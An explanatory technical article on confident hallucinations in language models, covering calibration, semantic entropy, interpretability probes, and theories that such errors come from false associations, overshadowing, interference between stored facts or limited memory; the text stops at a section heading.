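# Confident hallucination in language models: whether wrong answers come from coherent but mistaken internal representations

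## Confident errors, uncertain errors and miscalibration

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that continue text one piece at a time. They sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that no source supports, which researchers call hallucination. Some of these statements come with hardly any sign of doubt. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about eight billion adjustable parameters, names Saskatoon as the capital of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. Saskatoon is the province's largest city, but the capital is Regina. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded that the model gave this answer an average probability of 0.987 per piece of text.

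That answer is a confident error, or confident hallucination, meaning a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability, usually 0.95 or more. Such errors matter in practice because a common safeguard, withholding low-probability answers, does not catch them. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), lists this among the weaknesses of detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when it makes such an error. The model may have a coherent but false internal representation of Saskatchewan, or its certainty may have another source.

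### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, 36 in this model. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a second step processes each token's list separately, and the network adds the results to the existing numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. All hidden states in a model have the same length (1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller related model), so we can treat each one as a point in a space with that many dimensions and describe distances and regions in that space.

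After the last layer the network multiplies the latest token's hidden state by a large matrix. This gives a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For the Saskatchewan question, the highest logit was 4.35 above the next, so the top token was about 77 times ($e^{4.35}$) as probable as the second.

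A separate rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides all logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one shifts the odds further toward the more probable tokens. At temperature 0.5, the example's odds of 77 to 1 become about 6,000 to 1. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. The draw is the only random step in this procedure. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports that repeated runs of the same prompt on Qwen2.5-1.5B had identical probabilities at the first step and differed only after the first random choice.

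The probability of a whole answer $s$ with $N$ tokens, given the question $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often replace it with a per-token average, the geometric mean $\bar p$:

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x),\qquad \bar p=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Big)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ means the tokens before the $i$th. Huang and colleagues call an error confident when $\bar p$ reaches 0.95. This average can overstate the model's confidence in an answer. Eleven tokens with a mean of 0.95 have a joint probability of only 0.57. A five-token answer with one token at 0.8 and four near 1 still averages 0.956, even if the 0.8 token determines which person or city the answer names. The average can also understate confidence, because filler words such as "the official" have many alternatives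 and lower the score of a full sentence even when the model never varies its key fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concede that this kind of length normalisation works fairly well in experiments but has "little theoretical justification".

Some papers fit the threshold for certainty to data instead of fixing it at 0.95. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures of certainty: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, and the spread of meanings across samples. For each measure, it uses the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced set. For Mistral-7B with one of its prompts, the probability threshold was 0.5. *HACK* (2025), which fits its thresholds in the same way, reports that between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations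 that models produced despite having the right knowledge were highly certain. These percentages cannot be compared with counts of errors at 0.95, because an answer with a probability of 0.6 may count as certain under a fitted threshold but not under the fixed one.

### Single errors and long-run averages

An uncertain error is a wrong answer that the model gives with low probability, or one that changes when the model is asked again. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked several times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary.

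Confident and uncertain errors are events, and one can point to a particular instance of either. Miscalibration belongs to a large collection of answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy at every level $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{answer correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be right. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence will therefore make 50 confident errors, so no single confident error can show that a model is miscalibrated. A model can also be badly calibrated without making any confident errors. If it gives 1,000 answers at 60% confidence and only 300 are right, it is grossly overconfident, but none of its 700 errors has a confidence near 95%.

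Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a text predictor not yet trained as an assistant. It gave 1,444 answers with a mean probability of at least 0.95, and 38 of those (2.6%) were wrong. Perfect calibration would permit up to 5%. (Elsewhere in the same work the count for this model is 63, which is still below 5%.) The assistant version got 596 wrong out of 5,592, or 10.7%, which is more than calibration would permit. Even for the base model, calibration accounts only for how many confident errors to expect, not for why the model was sure of one falsehood and unsure of another.

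The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 400 with a mean confidence of 0.55, of which 45% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10=0.07$.

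A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 46% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.46 to every answer has an ECE of zero. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With three wrong and four right answers, there are twelve pairs to rank, and a detector that orders nine of them correctly scores 0.75.

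Research on miscalibration predates chatbots. Guo and colleagues, working mostly with image and document classifiers, found that deep networks of their day were overconfident, while smaller, older ones had been roughly calibrated. They favoured temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen to fit the network's confidence to its accuracy on held-out data. This improves calibration without changing the ranking of the candidates. Applied to Qwen3-8B, it might lower the probability of Saskatoon from 0.987 to 0.8, but Saskatoon would still be the model's answer.

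### Whether the same answer comes back

Probability is one sign of confidence and repetition is another. To measure repetition one has to decide when two answers are the same, and wording is a poor guide: "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and agree as answers to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature*, measures how much the meaning varies. The procedure starts by sampling several answers to one question, ten in their main experiments. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment in both directions, and answers that imply each other, given the question, go into one cluster. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the sorting as greedy: each new answer joins an existing cluster if it fits and otherwise opens its own. The last step computes the entropy over clusters,

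$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{i}P(C_i\mid x)\,\ln P(C_i\mid x)$$

where $P(C_i\mid x)$ is the share of probability that falls to cluster $C_i$. If the token probabilities are out of reach, as they were for GPT-4 when the work began, the share of samples in each cluster serves instead.

When ten samples all mean the same, there is one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. When they split 4, 3, 2 and 1 across four meanings, it is

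$$-(0.4\ln0.4+0.3\ln0.3+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)\approx1.28\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten different meanings give the maximum, $\ln 10\approx2.30$. Values from different papers may not be comparable. Simhi and colleagues print a formula that averages the logarithms over clusters without weighting them, which would give 1.51 for the same split.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, with LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. It can still overestimate a model's uncertainty. When some sampled answers to a question about the launch of a television service gave a full date and others only the year, the method put them in separate clusters, although the model had little uncertainty. A more fundamental limit is that the method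 does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to detect arbitrary errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave those remaining cases a formal definition. Let $r^{g}$ be the greedy answer to a question and $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be $k$ random samples. The greedy answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

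$$r_1\equiv r_2\equiv\dots\equiv r_k\equiv r^{g}$$

where $\equiv$ means that two answers entail each other. They set $k=15$ and the temperature to 0.5. A single sample with another meaning is enough to make the error inconsistent. Semantic entropy over a set of self-consistent samples is zero by construction, and every kind of detector that Tan and colleagues tried did worse on these errors than on others.

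Self-consistent errors and confident errors are closely related, but an error can be one without being the other. Suppose a one-token answer has only one alternative. If the answer has a probability of 0.95, all fifteen draws will return it in 46% of cases at temperature 1 and in 96% at temperature 0.5. If its probability is only 0.8, below the 0.95 threshold for confidence, all fifteen draws at temperature 0.5 will still return it about 40% of the time. Whether an error counts as self-consistent therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

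Huang and colleagues started from the confident errors of assistant models and resampled each one ten times at temperature 0.7, drawing only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In 68.4% of cases, all ten samples gave the same false name. The remaining cases are somewhat puzzling, because a token with a probability of 0.95 fills that 90% pool alone, so no other token could be drawn. The likeliest explanation is that $\bar p$ is an average, so several high-probability tokens can mask one with a lower probability. If so, a fair number of the errors that pass the 0.95 test contain at least one token the model was unsure of.

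### Instruments for looking inside

If a wrong answer is as probable as a right one and appears as often in repeated samples, researchers cannot distinguish the two using the model's outputs alone. They might be able to do so using its hidden states, which they have four main ways to examine.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the answer is correct. Tan and colleagues trained a small network on the hidden state of the answer's last token and tested it on the same set of questions and on a different one. A good score shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with correctness. That information could be about truth or about something correlated with it, such as how well known the subject is, and the model may not use it.

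The logit lens applies the model's final step too early. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer, runs it through the last normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, and reads off the probabilities that would result if the network stopped there:

$$p^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

In the Saskatchewan case, Regina ranked second at layer 16 and dropped to fourteenth near the end. The matrix is made for final states, so when the reading at an early layer is blank, the information may still be there in another form.

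Unlike probes and the logit lens, which only observe hidden states, activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run to see whether the output changes. Controls are essential because any disturbance might change the answer. Akarlar therefore compared the effect of patching in states from correct runs of the same prompt with the effect of patching in states from other prompts and from other wrong runs.

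Steering also changes hidden states while the model runs, but it adds a fixed direction to them instead of inserting a state from a particular run. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes "truthfulness" directions that made models' answers more truthful when researchers steered along them. Such results show that a direction can influence answers, but not that the model normally relies on it.

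### Four meanings of "coherent"

Researchers who say that a confident error is coherent, or reflects a consistent internal state, may mean any of four things. The table gives each a short name. "Belief" here means what a model answers across related questions and wordings, and does not imply that the model has a mind.

| Name | What it concerns | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One question and many samples | Sample answers and compare their meanings |
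| Closeness | Wrong answers to many questions | Measure the distances between their hidden states |
| Stability | One hidden state and its neighbours | Disturb the state and watch the outcome |
| Agreement | One answer and the model's other beliefs | Ask related questions and look for contradictions |

If a model confidently names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, we can test whether that error agrees with its other answers by asking which city the province's legislature sits in. If the model answers Regina, its confident error is inconsistent with its other answers about the province's geography.

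Stability has a precise form. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, write $f_\ell$ for the work of layer $\ell$ and $\mu^{(\ell)}$ for a reference point at that layer, and call the layer contractive on a region if some number $\alpha_\ell<1$ satisfies

$$\|f_\ell(h)-\mu^{(\ell+1)}\|\le\alpha_\ell\,\|h-\mu^{(\ell)}\|$$

for every state $h$ there. Each layer then shrinks the distance to the reference point. At $\alpha=0.8$, ten layers reduce a disturbance to about a tenth of its size. A region from which the network's later steps lead to the same outcome is a basin, by analogy with the land that drains into one lake.

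None of the four properties entails another, and repetition does not guarantee any of the other three. Every sample starts from the same hidden state, so fifteen identical answers test only that state, and nearby states might lead to different answers. A model can also repeat an answer under one wording that conflicts with its answer under another. Simhi and colleagues picked questions that models of 7 to 27 billion parameters answered correctly every time, then put them after a preamble in the voice of a child or a story about two students. Some answers became wrong but kept a low semantic entropy. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) likewise cites work in which consistency among samples overstated a model's reliability. Finally, repetition concerns one question at a time, so two errors that each recur in every sample may lie far apart in hidden-state space.

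A wrong path can also be stable even if the model does not always take it. Akarlar sampled Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts and found 27 that produced at least two right and two wrong answers. He then took wrong runs on eight of these prompts and patched in hidden states from right runs. At the best layer, 8 of 24 attempts produced a correct answer, 13 stayed wrong and 3 ended in neither, while plain resampling gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. The sample and the model are both small, but in these runs errors tended to resist correction once under way, even on questions the model often got right. Cherukuri and Varshney expect common misconceptions to form several basins, each with its own centre, so states in separate basins can be far apart even when each is stable.

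Hidden states that are close together at one layer may be separated by the next. Closeness also does not guarantee that the model will repeat an answer, because tightly clustered states can share a flat probability distribution over possible answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a little-known person, Brenda Johnston, whose birthplace a model gives as Portland. In LLaMA-3-8B, the states behind such guesses form a separate cluster. The state before the answer is the same whichever city is sampled. Even closeness and stability together do not guarantee that an answer agrees with the model's other answers. In the basin that Cherukuri and Varshney define, the model's output is the same whatever the input, and such an answer would conflict with much of what the model says about particular subjects.

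Finally, a false answer can agree with the model's other statements without being stable or having a distinct internal representation. An invented American birthplace for Johnston fits everything else the model says about her but may change with each sample. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" fits many true associations between Obama and the city, yet Cheang and colleagues found that the internal states for errors of this type are mixed in with those for correct answers and do not form a separate cluster. Researchers can test whether agreement brings stability by training a model on invented documents that contain a false fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the false belief takes hold better when the documents share the same invented background and state the belief directly, while their realism matters much less. But *Illusions of Confidence?* cites a series of studies in which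 beliefs from later training were more brittle under pressure than those from pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text.

### Four views of the cause

The four current explanations rely on different senses of the word. They can be true of different errors, and some can be true of the same error.

Cheang and colleagues, who studied LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, argue that a model recalls a false association by the same internal steps as a fact. For example, the link between Obama and Chicago yields a true statement about where he studied and a false one about where he was born. Cherukuri and Varshney, using several open models, and Akarlar, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, argue that wrong answers occupy their own regions of a model's internal space, which a computation enters easily and seldom leaves. Simhi and colleagues conclude from experiments with Mistral, Llama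 and Gemma models that a model can encode the right answer and still give a different one with high certainty. Huang and colleagues, who compared five pairs of open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, attribute most of the confidence to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that training and grading reward guessing over admitting doubt.

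## The view that a confident error is normal recall of a false association

When Qwen3-8B wrongly names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, it may be using the same recall process that it uses to name Paris as the capital of France. Cheang and colleagues hold this view of a large class of errors. It explains the model's confidence without a separate mechanism, because training text that often mentions Saskatchewan and Saskatoon together can make a false association as strong as a true one.

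### Three steps of recall

The usual account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute the model must supply. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

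Recall starts at the last token of the subject's name. In the early layers, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, adds information about the subject to that token's hidden state. Geva and colleagues used GPT-2's output matrix to score tokens against the hidden state for "Iron Man", and found tokens such as Marvel, Avenger and Stark near the top. In the later layers, almost half of the top fifty tokens for a typical subject were words that Wikipedia uses to describe it. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%.

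Next, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, then extract the attribute from the subject's state. To test this, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject over a window of five or nine layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, an attention step in at least one layer wrote the final answer into the last token as its top candidate. That answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's state, so the heads select one attribute from many.

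In Cheang and colleagues' slightly different summary, attention in the middle layers carries the enriched information about the subject to the last token, where the upper layers pick out the attribute. In both versions the subject influences the answer only through attention, so blocking that attention shows how much an answer depends on the subject. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, which left open whether wrong ones arise in the same way.

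### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested this with 12,293 prompts made from facts about people in the Wikidata database, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The prompts covered four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be correct answers to the same question, so Obama's supposed birth in Chicago illustrates their idea but is not from their test set. They ran the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with greedy decoding.

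They ran each prompt normally and again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, and measured how far the output probabilities moved from $P$ to $P'$. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,P')=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k P'_k\ln\frac{P'_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+P')$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the subject lowers the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If it lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is only 0.002.

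A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's.

The average is a high threshold, and many correct answers must fall below it. The unassociated class therefore includes both blind guesses and wrong answers that depend on the subject only slightly less than an average fact does. A lower threshold would move some of the latter into the associated class, so 16% may well understate how often LLaMA's errors draw on what it has learned about the subject.

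### The tight cluster belongs to ignorance

Cheang and colleagues then compared how the network processed each class. These results are for LLaMA-3-8B, and Mistral's were similar. In the early layers, the subject's hidden states had about the same average length (norm) for associated errors as for facts, while for unassociated errors the average fell to about 95% of that in layers 10 to 15. In the middle layers, attention passed a large contribution from the subject to the last token for both facts and associated errors, and a smaller one for unassociated errors. Strong attention to the subject thus accompanied confident falsehoods as well as facts on these prompts, although earlier work had proposed it as a sign of a true answer.

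They measured the cosine similarity between states at the last token. Cosine similarity is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the early layers it was about 0.9 within every class. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 among facts and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors.

In LLaMA, guesses about obscure people cluster together, while confident errors based on false associations are scattered among the facts. If these errors shared some internal mark of falsehood, they should lie close together. The guesses probably cluster because all prompts for one relation share their wording, so their last-token states start out nearly alike. Information about the subject then moves each state in a different direction. When the model has little information about the person, the state moves less and stays close to the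 others.

The silhouette coefficient measures this separation. For each state, $a$ is the mean distance to others in its class and $b$ is the mean distance to the other class. The coefficient is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is near 1 for well-separated classes and near 0 for mixed ones. It was 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Mistral between unassociated errors and facts, but 0.002 and −0.001 between associated errors and facts. The exact values could depend on the mix of relations. For example, if questions about dates of birth were more common among the unassociated errors than among the facts, their shared wording would make those errors look more alike. But such a mix seems unlikely to make associated errors this hard to distinguish from facts. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong answers occupy their own regions (basins), unless there are very many small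 ones.

The classes also differ in confidence. The output distributions for facts and associated errors had low entropy, with most of the probability on a few names, while those for unassociated errors spread the probability over many. But Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on the subject and set no minimum probability, so "associated" and "confident" errors overlap only partly. For example, an answer can depend heavily on the subject and still have a probability of 0.6.

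Associated errors were more common in answers about popular people, with popularity measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed people, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about one in 95 errors to nearly three in ten. Cheang and colleagues infer that associated errors may account for a substantial part of the errors users meet, since users tend to ask about well-known subjects. Even for the most-viewed people, however, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

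### Detectors and refusals

If associated errors arise the same way as facts, a detector based on the model's internal states should have trouble telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one class, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried signals that need no access to hidden states. The table gives AUROC values for separating each class of error from correct answers.

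| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

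The models assigned associated errors about as much probability as correct answers, so answer probability could not distinguish them. Agreement among samples did somewhat better, so at least some of these errors must change when the model is asked again. The best probe scored 0.69, clearly above chance, so hidden states contain some information about whether an associated answer is right, but not enough to rely on. At one setting, the LLaMA probe detected 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the corresponding figures were 87% and 7.5%.

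A probe trained on 2,000 examples may also miss a signal that a better one would find, and other researchers' probes separate true statements from false ones quite well. The low scores are strong evidence that these particular detectors work poorly, but weaker evidence that the models' states contain no better signal.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to decline questions through refusal tuning. This method trains a model further on questions it gets wrong, with a refusal such as "I don't know" as the target, and on questions it gets right, with its original answer as the target. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had produced associated errors at nearly the same rate as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new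 ones, presumably because they had too little in common for it to learn a general rule.

### Why a false link can beat a true one

These results suggest that associated errors resemble facts inside the network, but they don't explain why a model recalls the wrong association when the training text contained the right one. One possible explanation is frequency. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

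To study this under control, they trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. In $m$ sequences some shared tokens appeared with a distinguishing token $a$ and led to the answer $A$. In a smaller number, $n$, the same shared tokens appeared with $b$ and led to $B$. Every training example was true in this small world. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees $b$ and still answers $A$. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model correctly gave $A$ for $a$, and found that the ratio $R$ grew with the logarithm of relative popularity $P=m/n$:

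$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance thus adds the same amount of error, and going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Error also rose with the logarithm of model size, and with the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing part. In the North Korean prompt, a single word has to compete with six others.

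The pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts. These experiments show that imbalance alone can cause false answers, even when the training data contains no errors. The evidence is weaker for naturally occurring facts. They examined OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge.

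In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied natural errors by asking six models, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and GPT-3.5, about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They counted how often each answer appeared in the same Wikipedia article as the subject of the question. For films and songs, all six models had higher confidence in wrong answers that appeared more often with the subject. With other measures of popularity held fixed, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. For birthplaces the correlation was close to zero, probably because a player and a city rarely appear together.

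So association does seem to increase confidence, but it is less clear whether it also explains which wrong answer a model gives. Only 20% to 40% of the wrong answers co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. A larger share, 40% to 70%, were more popular overall than the right answer, but GPT-3.5's typical wrong film director was more obscure than the right one, with links from 5 Wikipedia language editions compared with 21. Many errors must therefore have a cause other than a stronger association in the text, or come from associations that Wikipedia counts do not capture.

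A controlled experiment that doesn't rely on the attention-based labels of Cheang and colleagues gives the view firmer support. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$ a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise they drew it at random. They then trained small GPT-2-style models on some of these people and asked about others. Several hallucination detectors worked well at $\rho=0$, but all of them, including entropy measures and probes on hidden states, deteriorated sharply as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. SmolLM2, a real model with 1.7 billion parameters, showed the same decline after further training on the invented people.

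The models had never seen these people, so a familiar surname is enough to cause a confident, association-driven error without any knowledge of the individual. The confidence is not unreasonable, because at $\rho=0.9$ a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, and the confident errors are the exceptions. Increasing the models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not remove the problem.

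Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models were more confident and consistent when the entities in the question and answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. In GPT-OSS and Qwen3, the two open models whose internal signals they could test, most detectors were barely better than chance for the entities that appeared together most often.

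Post-training can also add false associations. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, report that rewarding models for correct final answers also made them better at recalling false statements from the reasoning that led to those answers. Across six Qwen and Olmo models, recall rose by 4.83 points for these statements, compared with 0.17 points for similar statements they were not trained on.

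### Errors as interference between stored facts

Frequency explains why one association is stronger than another, but not why a question about the capital activates the largest city at all. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in which a subject's vector is a sum of its attributes, one for each relation, and the MLP selects the part that the question asks for. They prove that a one-layer network can store $R$ relations for $N$ subjects in this way if its vectors have on the order of $R\log N$ dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the attributes must share them, and a question about one relation also picks up part of the attribute for another.

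An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce Saskatoon. Suppose a model stores Regina as the capital with strength 4 and Saskatoon as the largest city with strength 10, each along its own direction. To answer a question about the capital, the model reads along the first direction. If the two directions are at right angles, Regina scores 4 and Saskatoon 0, and the softmax gives Regina 98%. If lack of space forces the directions to overlap, with a cosine of 0.7, Saskatoon scores $0.7\times10=7$ and gets 95%, so the model makes a confident error even though both stored facts are true.

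The same arithmetic applies to two subjects with similar vectors. If a little-known woman's vector is close to a famous relative's, a question about her father may retrieve the relative's father instead.

To see which errors occur in practice, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer networks on 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, with vectors too short to store all the facts. In 78% to 84% of errors, the network gave the right subject's answer to a different relation. A wrong answer chosen at random would match one of these 0.37% of the time. Confusions with a nearby subject and confusions with an attribute close to the correct one each made up about 3% of errors. When the researchers fixed the input vectors at random values, so that the network could not arrange them by meaning, 39% of errors were wrong-relation errors, compared with 84% in a network of similar accuracy.

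But these toy errors were not confident. With 48 dimensions, the network gave the correct attribute 36% of the probability on average and the subject's other attributes a combined 34%. We can see why from my example, where the confident error depended on one fact being much stronger than the other. If both had strength 4, Saskatoon would score 2.8 and Regina would still be the top answer, with 77% of the probability. The networks learned arbitrary facts with no built-in differences in frequency, whereas real text has many such differences. Interference and overshadowing together could therefore produce confident errors that interference alone would not.

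It is not yet known whether they do so in large models. In five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a simple linear map could often recover a subject's attributes from its hidden state, which fits the first half of the theory. They did not test whether the models' errors come from interference. The Saskatchewan case fits the theory only partly. Saskatoon is the right answer to another question about the province, but Regina's late fall in the ranking was steeper than competition between two stored facts would produce.

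### Errors from a memory that is too small

A second theory is about what any memory of limited size can do, whatever the network's internal layout. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has to judge whether a claim belongs to a set of known facts. The facts follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer them, and they are rare among all plausible claims.

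Suppose a model must store the birthdays of 1,000 people and has 3 bits for each. Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, so the model can divide the year into eight groups of about 46 days and store which group contains each birthday. It can then safely reject any proposed date outside a person's group. But it cannot tell the true birthday from the 45 or so wrong dates in the same group, so it has to give all of them the same score.

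Guo and Li prove that something similar holds for the best possible memory in general, when one measures errors by log-loss, the usual training objective. Every fact receives the same high score $x^*$. A share $q$ of the non-facts receives exactly that score too, and the rest receive 0. The memory needed for each fact is

$$b=\log_2\frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

With three bits of memory per fact, one in eight non-facts scores among the facts, and with ten bits, one in 1,024 does. No score threshold can exclude these false claims without also excluding the facts. Using the limited memory differently, such as by forgetting some facts completely, gives a worse result under this objective.

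The shared score depends on how training weights facts and non-facts. If the two classes have equal total weight, the loss is $-\ln x-q\ln(1-x)$, which is lowest at $x=1/(1+q)$. With 3 bits, the score is 0.89. With 4.25 bits, it rises to 0.95, and one non-fact in 19 shares it. Extra memory therefore makes confident errors rarer, but the model is more confident in those that remain. If every individual date had the same weight instead, the model should give each of the 46 dates in a group a score of only about 2%.

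Guo and Li checked the prediction on small networks that learned to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some non-facts scored as high as the facts, and the networks came within about 12% of the theoretical minimum memory. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 made-up identity numbers or real book numbers, and it came within 14% to 22% of the minimum.

The theorem explains why a model may accept a false claim as readily as a true one, but it explains less well why a model would produce one particular falsehood with a probability of 0.95. A model with 46 equally good candidates for a birthday would have to divide its probability among them, so near-certainty needs a further cause, such as a difference in how often the dates appear. The theory also fits obscure dates and names better than it fits the capital of a Canadian province, which appears in a great many texts.

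### How far the evidence is circular

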